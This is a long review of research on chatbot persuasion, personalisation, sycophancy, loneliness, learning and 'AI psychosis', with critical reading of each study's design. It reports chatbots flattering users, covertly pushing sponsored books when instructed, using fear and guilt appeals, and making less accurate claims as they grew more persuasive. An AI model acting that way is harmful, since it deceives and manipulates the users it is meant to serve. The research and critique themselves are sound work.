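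It is misleading to say that AI nearly triples the sale of sponsored books, from 22% to 61%, because most of the increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to sell them. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot without that instruction raised the figure by only 4.4 points (second row), which could easily be chance. The search engine had no equivalent sales pitch, such as a glowing review by the same model next to each sponsored book, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of salesmanship.

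The result still matters to anyone who shops this way, because a company can write such an instruction in one sentence. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Labels and a warning did not reduce its influence by a statistically significant amount.

### What a chatbot knows about the user

People tend to fear personalisation most, but so far the evidence for it is weaker than for interactivity. Hackenburg's team gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and gave others nine further details as well, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a chatbot to provide information added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

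An experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025 seems to contradict this. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in online debates when it had personal details about the people it was debating. But a chatbot with a profile differs from a human debater both in being a chatbot and in having the profile, and either difference could explain its success. Hackenburg's estimate comes from comparing chatbots that had personal information with chatbots that didn't, so it measures the effect of personalisation itself.

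The choice of comparison also changed the answer within a single project. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and others in which every chatbot tailored its answers to the user. An analysis afterwards found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. The researchers then ran a fourth experiment with a control group that got untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

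The results of two trials from 2026 conflict more sharply. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked the shares of three drug companies, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, income or age. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or more often right than the others did.

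In Yazan's trial, 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and a chatbot then argued against them. Some of the chatbot's four versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The version with no tailoring or friendly touches was the most persuasive. All four swayed people, though, and most of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

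One possible explanation is that personal facts persuade when they are relevant to the decision. An investor's age affects how long they can keep their money invested, whereas a love of football has nothing to do with flood barriers. This would also fit the small effect in politics, where a person's age or gender is often a poor reason to support a policy. But the two trials differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

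If it is right, there is some cause for concern. A good financial adviser also considers a client's age and income, but those facts influence what the adviser recommends. In the shares trial, the researchers had assigned the chatbot's ranking in advance, by rotation, so the same 30-year-old teacher could have heard equally personal reasons for the opposite ranking.

Most of these experiments used limited personalisation. A questionnaire about age and party affiliation collects much less information than a person might give a chatbot over a year. The untailored chatbots also adapted somewhat, because they could respond to whatever the participant typed, and in the shares trial they even had the participant's initial ranking and reasons. These experiments therefore measure the effect of giving a chatbot extra information about the user. Some of the benefit of adapting to people may already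 be included in the advantage of conversation.

### Memory and five days of advice

Studies of single conversations can't test the effects of a chatbot remembering earlier ones. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. One group used a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, another used one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group used one that had neither.

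People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. Average closeness hardly differed between the groups, at 4.16 points in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. The team concludes that repeated exposure affects closeness, and how competent and useful people think the chatbot is, more than personalisation does.

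The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than for the second. The researchers randomised personalisation, but every participant talked to a chatbot. No comparison group went without a chatbot or talked to a person instead for the five days, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the chatbot and how much from getting used to the task and its questions. The one-week social media detox had the same weakness.

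The null result for personalisation has limits too. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30 SD, five times the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook for six weeks. With about 330 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a difference of 0.10 SD only about a quarter of the time, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect. It is good evidence that five days of personalisation doesn't make people feel much closer to a chatbot, but it can't show what a year would do. In another trial, Kirk and others also found no effect of memory on users' social and emotional health.

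Personalisation did have some effects, not all of them worrying. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot had a memory. But people whose chatbot had the questionnaire were afterwards 0.29 SD more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group was. Both personalised groups were also less inclined than the control group to call seeking advice from chatbots acceptable.

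On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The groups probably differed because the researchers had given the personalised chatbots different instructions from the control version. A trial of "memory" may therefore be testing several differences at once.

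### A human manner and too much agreement

The evidence that a friendly manner makes chatbots more persuasive is weak. Yazan's warm chatbot, which greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis, was less persuasive than the plain one without tailoring. In the shares trial, Rahman and colleagues also matched the chatbot's style to each participant's personality, with no reliable effect on participants' decisions. However, a chatbot that uses emojis in one conversation is only superficially imitating a person, and someone may grow fond of a chatbot without becoming easier to persuade.

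Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, moves people further in the direction they already lean. Most persuasion experiments can miss this because they give the chatbot a position to argue for and measure whether people move towards it. If half the people who describe a quarrel think they were mostly in the right and half think they were mostly in the wrong, a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes the two groups in opposite directions. The shifts then cancel out in the average, just as the effects of good and bad uses of screens can cancel out in a study of total screen time.

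Akbulut and colleagues summarise the research on sycophantic chatbots. Myra Cheng and others found that several models gave more sycophantic advice than ordinary people did. In later experiments, they found that sycophantic advice made people in a conflict less willing to act for the other person's benefit. Ibrahim and others found that using sycophantic chatbots for longer left people less satisfied with human company.

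Of the five features, sycophancy has the most direct connection to harm. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he may never apologise to her. A friend could also take his side, but a radio serial could not. However, what people say they intend to do in an experiment may not match what they do at home. Sycophancy also isn't essential to chatbots, since developers can train a model to disagree more. Evidence that a flattering version causes harm is therefore a reason to change the model before trying to keep people away from chatbots.

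### From influence to harm

Most of these experiments measured influence, which can be good for people. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which personalised conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months.

Akbulut and Elasmar's team separates two ways manipulation can harm someone. The process is wrong in itself if it bypasses a person's ability to reason, even if the manipulation fails. The outcome is harmful only if the person's beliefs or actions change against their interests. When the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, the share of its public policy replies containing such tactics rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet it was no more effective on that subject than it was without those instructions. Measuring outcomes alone would therefore have shown little difference between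 the two versions, even though the process was worse when Gemini was told to manipulate.

The book experiment is stronger evidence of hidden influence than of bad outcomes. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average no worse than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as those who had used the search engine. When they learned what had happened, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep it. A real sponsor might pay to promote a book that few people would otherwise want, which could do more harm.

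Hackenburg's team found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is troubling because voters persuaded by false claims are worse informed, whichever side they end up on.

People who think AI is different can point out that these experiments were much milder than real use. Participants talked for a few minutes, or for five days, with chatbots that had only brief information about their lives. A company can keep years of conversations and train its models on what works. Hackenburg's team improved a small, freely available model by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and using the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Comics publishers had no way to test several versions of each page on each child. Outsiders could also buy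 the comics and judge them, but they can't examine chatbots the same way because the conversations are private and no two are the same.

Sceptics can answer that years of use might also make people bored or wary, and that the measured advantages are modest. Giving a chatbot a user's personal details adds less than half a point on a 100-point scale in political persuasion. Much of chatbots' persuasiveness seems to come from the number of facts they offer, and pamphlets can persuade in the same way. The researchers also paid people to take part in these conversations, whereas a user at home can stop. And people have always dealt with relatives and salesmen who answer back, know their weaknesses and flatter them. That comparison isn't entirely reassuring, though, because Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and than people with a financial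 incentive to persuade.

On this evidence, a chatbot would probably change someone's mind more than a leaflet would. There is much less evidence that this is because the chatbot uses detailed information about the person, although no trial has yet followed people who confided in the same chatbot for years. The results also do not show whether chatbots make their users lonely or dependent, because nearly all the experiments measured opinions and choices.

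## Average effects of chatbots on loneliness, dependence and learning

Most persuasion experiments end when someone changes an opinion or picks a book. Parents and teachers worry more that months of use may make people lonelier, make them dependent on a chatbot, or stop students from learning. Researchers have now run trials on each of these fears, mostly with adults and mostly for two to four weeks. The trials measured average effects, not rare, severe harms.

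### A chatbot at five strengths

The largest trials of companionship tested only whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people affects them differently from one that doesn't. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the friendliness of a single model, Llama-3.1-70B. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's replies in a chosen direction when added to its internal calculations. Theirs made the model joke, profess feelings and claim experiences of its own. They created five versions of the chatbot, ranging from the coldest, with the whole vector subtracted, to the warmest, with the whole vector added. In a preliminary study with 297 people, friendliness rose steadily with the amount of the vector added, and the replies stayed coherent.

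The team then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (which mostly made no difference). In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the month-long trial. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

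| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, easily chance |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
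| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Within a month, the warm chatbots lost most of their appeal relative to the cold ones, partly because people tired of them and partly because people came to like the cold ones more. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting, an idea from addiction research that a person can keep seeking an experience while enjoying it less.

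The average difference of 6 points in sadness is well established, but the evidence that it grew is weaker. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and the steeper rise for warm versions only just reached significance (p = 0.045). The size of the 6-point difference is also hard to judge, though it would be 0.2 standard deviations (SD) if answers had an SD of 30 points.

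Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, half the maximum. The team also used another model to rate the friendliness of 100 commercial and open models. The median model released in 2025 scored a little over a quarter of the maximum, and scores were rising towards the dose that people in the trial liked best.

The trial found no effect on emotional health, and its interval is narrow enough to exclude an average difference as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks. Using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for a month therefore makes very little difference to the average adult's depression or anxiety. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

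These results don't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would be without one, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot and any harm common to the warm and cold versions would cancel out. The second trial offers a rough comparison. People who talked about personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health afterward as people who had only one conversation, while those who talked about politics had slightly better emotional health. Kirk's team suggests that personal conversations might take the place of something more useful. But the team did not assign people to the two trials at random, and few would have predicted that discussing British policy with a chatbot for a month would improve anyone's emotional health. Another team should repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

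### Is attachment the same as dependence?

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team calls a signal of dependency. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 23% is below the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that liking fell in about 41% of participants and wanting rose in about 68%.

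The comparison between versions is better evidence. Roughly 25% of people given a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those given a cold one, or one more case for every 23 people. The team used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and got p = 0.025. The two-sided test that most researchers use would give about 0.05. Among people who had a warm chatbot and also talked about personal matters, the difference was larger, at one more case for every 11 people, and much less likely to be due to chance.

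Even so, these people reported growing sadness at the end of a ten-minute conversation. Nobody established that they had lost control of their use or had trouble coping with ordinary life, and critics of AI addiction scales would want evidence of this before using the word "addiction".

People's behaviour can reveal more than their reports of sadness. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. That implies a rise from about 28% to 44%, not the doubling in likelihood that Kirk's team reports. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness.

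People who chose an AI companion for themselves show stronger signs of attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, reports that after the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder and contained more language associated with poor mental health. The backlash was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more.

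The date of Replika's change had nothing to do with any one user's troubles, which helps separate the effects of the change from those troubles. But people who post on a forum about their companion are likely to be the most attached, so we can't tell from the posts how common such grief is. The posts do show that a company can hurt some users by changing a product, even if the companion had been good for them until then.

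### Word games, strangers and going without

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with a non-AI activity, word games. After three weeks of at least ten minutes a day, the two randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The word games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

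The trial ended with 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the other, so it is a weak test. A simple comparison would detect a difference of 0.3 SD less than half the time, and one of 0.1 SD about one time in ten. The trial makes a large average effect over three weeks unlikely, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless thought one finding might be cause for concern. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52. Most of them thought the effect was good. But how humanlike they found the chatbot was unrelated to their scores on an 18-question measure of social health, so they may have been wrong that it had changed their social lives. People who played the word games and attributed a mind to them also said the games had affected their relationships more (0.33), so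 some people probably just give higher ratings whatever the question.

Whether a chatbot seems helpful may depend on what it replaces. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a short journal entry each day. Loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and texting Sam reduced it no more than journaling did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. De Freitas objects that the pairs of students had briefly met in person first, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection matters more because part of the benefit may have come from meeting someone new on campus.

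De Freitas's own experiments had more positive results. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not build up, which resembles the brief lift in mood that Kirk's team found. The measured effect on loneliness therefore depends on whether researchers ask people how lonely they feel right after a conversation or at the end of a month.

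The trials in older adults, who are often suggested as the people with most to gain, are too small to show whether the technology reduces loneliness or increases it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with a total of 190 people. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

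The most direct evidence that chatbots might make people lonelier comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a study that had 306 users give up AI for 14 days and 319 give it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028), and its members spent more time with other people. They were also more satisfied with their social interactions, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

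A p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect might be twice the estimate or almost zero. Participants' expectations could also explain some of the effect. The comparison group took a break too, as in the big Facebook trial, but people who give up AI for two weeks have more reason to expect a change than people who give it up for a day. The trial also covered AI in general, so some of the effect may have little to do with companion chatbots. For example, a programmer who asks a colleague for help instead of a chatbot will talk to people more.

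### Heavy users and the passage of time

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned the kind of chatbot, such as text or voice, and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. The trial therefore did not test whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, though people often cite it as experimental evidence for that claim.

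The assigned conditions had no significant effects, according to the revised version of October 2025. People who chose to use the chatbot more were worse off, but that is a correlation, with the same weakness as one from a survey. Someone whose partner moves out in the first week may well chat more and be lonelier by the fourth. Although the paper's subtitle includes the word "randomized", the trial doesn't rule this out, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

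Following people for longer helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least once, 979 answered all four times, and between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

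Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people later used chatbots more, whichever way loneliness was measured. Heavier chatbot use also predicted greater emotional isolation later, the kind of link that would indicate harm, but it did not predict later social connection, the broader measure. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is a more stable trait and harder to shift. This is plausible, but a researcher who expected no harm could as easily have called the broader measure the better one. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. They accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but gradually losing touch with friends could still raise both isolation and chatbot use from one survey to the next.

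*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for about a year. Its subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", is stronger than its figures support. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link ran through use at the end of the year, when people who used the chatbot more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β = 0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a tiny indirect link of about −0.02.

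The order of events is also unclear. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same final survey, and had not asked about time with other people a year earlier. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to a character instead, which would produce the same three associations. Heavy users were less likely to return for the second survey, as were people with higher well-being. The team corrected for this as far as its data allowed, but nobody knows how the heavy users who dropped out were doing.

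### How these results could all be right

A chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening but have no lasting effect, and lonely people may still use it the most. Suppose a man's loneliness is usually 50 on a 100-point scale, and talking to a chatbot lowers it by 5 points for the evening. Researchers who question him right after a conversation will find a benefit, but those who question him on the last day of the month, before he has chatted, will find none. If he uses the chatbot mostly in bad months, when his loneliness is at 60, a survey will show that heavy use and loneliness are correlated.

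The chatbot could also be harming him slowly. If he starts skipping his weekly evening with a friend because he has already talked about his day, he may be lonelier after a year. A trial that asks for ten minutes a day would probably miss this, because few people would have to cancel an evening out to fit that in. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports an average of about 5.5 hours a week among 467 survey respondents who used AI socially. That is nearly five times the minimum in the Replika trial and more than six times what Kirk's team asked of its participants.

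Sahandi and Banks also found that people with closer bonds to an AI felt much more cared for in that relationship, but their loneliness hardly differed from other users'. One survey can't show whether the bond failed to help or whether it helped people who would otherwise have been lonelier. But the finding explains how users can sincerely praise a companion while remaining about as lonely as before.

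On present evidence, using a chatbot for a few minutes a day has little effect on the average adult's loneliness over a month. The deactivation trial provides some evidence that ordinary use slightly increases loneliness. The claim that companion chatbots are making people much lonelier rests on correlations that could arise because lonely people are more likely to use them. The claim that they cure loneliness is no better supported.

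These trials include few teenagers, the group the public worries about most. Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, a research summary from October 2026, warns of "meaningful risks" from children's attachment to humanlike AI. The findings it highlights are about trust, attachment and satisfaction. For example, nearly a third of teenagers find talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to people. These findings are reasons to run trials with younger users, but none of them shows a measured rise in loneliness.

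### Practice and exams

Claims about learning are easier to check, because schools already test what students can do alone. The most common mistake is to measure performance while students are still using the AI. Suppose students who practise alone solve 6 problems out of 10, and students who practise with a chatbot solve 9. In a later exam without the chatbot, the first group solves 6 and the second solves 5. A study that ended with the practice session would report a large improvement in mathematics and miss the chatbot group's lower exam score.

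Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this pattern in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a randomised trial with high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot that would supply answers, another with a version designed to give hints, and a third without AI. Both chatbots improved students' performance during practice. When students then took an exam unaided, those who had used the chatbot that supplied answers did worse than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

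This trial passes most of the earlier checks. It tested a specific exposure, assigned it at random, and measured exam marks, which matter outside the laboratory. The difference between the two chatbots also suggests a cause, since students who can get the answer have less reason to work it out. But the trial covered one subject for a short time, and students may change how they use a chatbot after learning that they failed an exam. Schools would need results from other subjects and a full year of lessons before concluding that the effect is general.

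A much smaller study got far more attention. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions. The researchers called the possible long-term drawback "cognitive debt", and news reports soon warned that ChatGPT was damaging people's brains. The team asked journalists not to describe the findings that way.

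Brain activity can be expected to fall when a machine does part of a task, just as leg activity falls when people drive instead of walk. The drop becomes a harm only if people later write worse without the machine. Some ChatGPT users did write unaided in the study's last session, but only a fraction of the participants took part, and the comparison group had already practised writing unaided in the earlier sessions. The recordings can support a claim about what happens while people write with ChatGPT. A writing test some months later would be better evidence about lasting damage than more brain recordings.

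### The claims so far

| Claim | Best design so far | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbots make people lonelier than unfriendly ones | Kirk and colleagues: randomised, 2,028 adults, four weeks | Social health 0.04 SD better (−0.02 to 0.10) | Teenagers; hours of use a week instead of minutes |
| Using AI makes people lonelier than going without | *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*: randomised, 625 people, two weeks | β = −0.099 for loneliness after quitting | A replication; a trial of companion users alone; people who have not started yet |
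| Companions relieve loneliness | Li and colleagues: randomised, students, two weeks | No better than a journal, worse than a fellow student | Isolated people who have nobody else to text |
| Chatbots make people dependent | Kirk and colleagues, as above | 6 points more sadness out of 100 with warm versions | Evidence of lost control or trouble in daily life |
| AI stops students learning | Bastani and colleagues: randomised, school mathematics | Lower unaided marks with answers on demand, largely avoided with hints | Other subjects; a full school year |
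| AI does lasting damage to thinking | Kosmyna and colleagues: small laboratory study | No estimate of lasting damage | A large trial with an unaided test months later |

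## Rare, severe harms: chatbots, delusions and suicide

The trials of companionship found little effect on the average adult, but severe harm to a few people can barely change an average. Suppose a month of talking to a chatbot triggers a psychotic illness in 1 user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 participants would have an 82% chance of including no cases. If one did occur, and that person's emotional health fell by 3 SD, the trial's average would fall by only 0.0015 SD. Among a billion users, the same risk would mean 100,000 cases. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 2 in 10,000.

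Most of what people know about such harms therefore comes from case reports, which are accounts of individuals who fell ill or died. A case report can show that a harm is possible and worth looking for, but not how common it is, because people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well don't make the news. It also rarely settles whether the person would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

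### What "AI psychosis" can mean

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, disorganised thinking or delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for psychosis that begins or gets worse while someone is using a chatbot intensively. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported cases involve mostly delusions and few hallucinations. Common themes are a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance in which the chatbot returns the user's love.

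Psychiatrists do not recognise "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether they should. A shared definition would help doctors count cases, much as drug regulators record side effects. But the name implies that AI causes the psychosis, just as "moral panic" implies that a threat is exaggerated. Doctors can also record chatbot use as a contributing factor under existing diagnoses.

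John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when news stories about "AI psychosis" began, but didn't see one. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, he explains a scheme he developed with Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux that sorts cases by the chatbot's role. The last column of the table adds what each role implies about how the same person would have fared without a chatbot.

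| Role | What happens | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Catalyst** | The chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | The person would probably have stayed well |
| **Amplifier** | It worsens symptoms the person already had | Ill, but less severely |
| **Co-author** | It helps develop a story over time that encourages risky action | Perhaps ill, but less likely to act |
| **Object** | It becomes what the delusion is about | Probably just as ill, with a different delusion |

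Torous describes someone in the early stages of schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. People have also had delusions about radio and television, but that doesn't mean these cause psychosis. A chatbot that only worsens an existing illness can still do serious harm. In another of his examples, a patient who is managing an illness well begins a fake romance with a chatbot, stays up all night and withdraws from other people.

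Torous thinks catalyst cases are very rare. They are also hard to identify, because someone may have had mild symptoms for months before anyone noticed. A chatbot that looks like the catalyst in a news story may have amplified existing symptoms.

### Four estimates and what they count

People often quote four estimates as if they measured how common AI psychosis is. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in Denmark. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*.

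| Source | Who counts as a case | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | Patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot had worsened their mental illness | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 38, or 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have made worse | 215,712 patients who received mental health care | 28, or 0.013% |
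| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | About 800 million weekly users | 0.07%, or about 560,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten | People who seemed to a friend, relative or colleague to have AI psychosis | About 623,400 people close to 4,156 respondents | 77, or 1 in 8,000 |

The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence, since one is a share of psychiatric patients and the other is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week.

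The Danish researchers searched the notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Two of them read the relevant notes and resolved any disagreements by discussion, according to PsyPost. Delusions had worsened in only 11 of the 38 patients, and the rest had other problems, such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The count misses any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls it "the tip of the iceberg". But the count could also include patients who would have got worse anyway. Such notes became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Because everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, the study can't show how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

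The Vanderbilt team counted only patients with a psychotic disorder as cases but divided by everyone who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The share would be higher among patients with a psychotic disorder alone and lower in the general population. OpenAI's estimate is five times as high and covers different people over one week instead of more than three years, though Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with it.

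They rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, an object in 6 and a catalyst in 3, and one case fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, a member of the team, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

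OpenAI's figure includes mania and covers only "possible" signs. The company admits that its system has to tolerate some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. When real cases are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than correct flags. If 200 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else will flag about 680 people, or 0.07% of users. Nearly three-quarters of those flagged will be false positives.

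Even a perfect count would include people who were ill before they first used ChatGPT. If 1% of users have an illness that involves psychosis or mania, and 7% of those show signs in any given week, then the same 0.07% of users would show signs each week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would show signs the following week too, so adding up the weekly counts would not give the number of new cases in a year.

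Alexander's is the only one of the four that tries to estimate new cases per year in the general population. His respondents didn't know the survey's subject beforehand. He asked about people "close to you", which he defined as family, co-workers and the 100 closest friends. He guessed that this came to about 150 people per respondent, and rounded his estimate to 1 in 10,000 people a year. To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. But respondents know their friends' names and may not know about a delusion that a friend hides. They also had to judge whether AI was involved, and some may have blamed it wrongly.

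Respondents described 60 plausible cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify them. Nineteen people already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors, and 16 had only become eccentric. The other 6 had become fully psychotic with no reported risk factor, and Alexander based his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on them. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 37,000, even if chance were the only source of error. He offers both estimates as rough orders of magnitude, and they are reasonable as such.

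### How many cases would happen anyway

None of these estimates is compared with how many of the same people would have become psychotic without chatbots. If 27 in every 100,000 people developed a psychotic disorder each year, a rate assumed here for illustration, a billion chatbot users would include 270,000 new cases a year, or more than 700 a day, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If only 1 in 100 of these people had confided in a chatbot for hours a day before falling ill, journalists could find 2,700 alarming stories a year. The real rate depends on the population and on how researchers look for cases, and *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) examined both.

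People at risk of psychosis seem to use chatbots more heavily, which would make such coincidences more common. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Those with more early signs of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. Among chatbot users, though, 22% of those with more early signs used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

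By the same arithmetic, chatbots could cause harm without a noticeable rise in total cases, so the lack of a rise would not justify dismissing the harm. If Alexander's strict estimate is right and chatbots cause all of those cases, a billion users would have 280,000 new cases a year instead of 270,000, an increase of less than 4%. In a country with 10 million users, that would mean 100 cases on top of 2,700. Chance alone can change a yearly total by that much, and changes in diagnosis or drug use could change it further.

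Nobody appears to have published a study of whether psychosis has become more common as chatbots have spread. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* calls for long-term population studies. A study that found no increase would rule out a very large effect but could easily miss 10,000 cases in a billion people.

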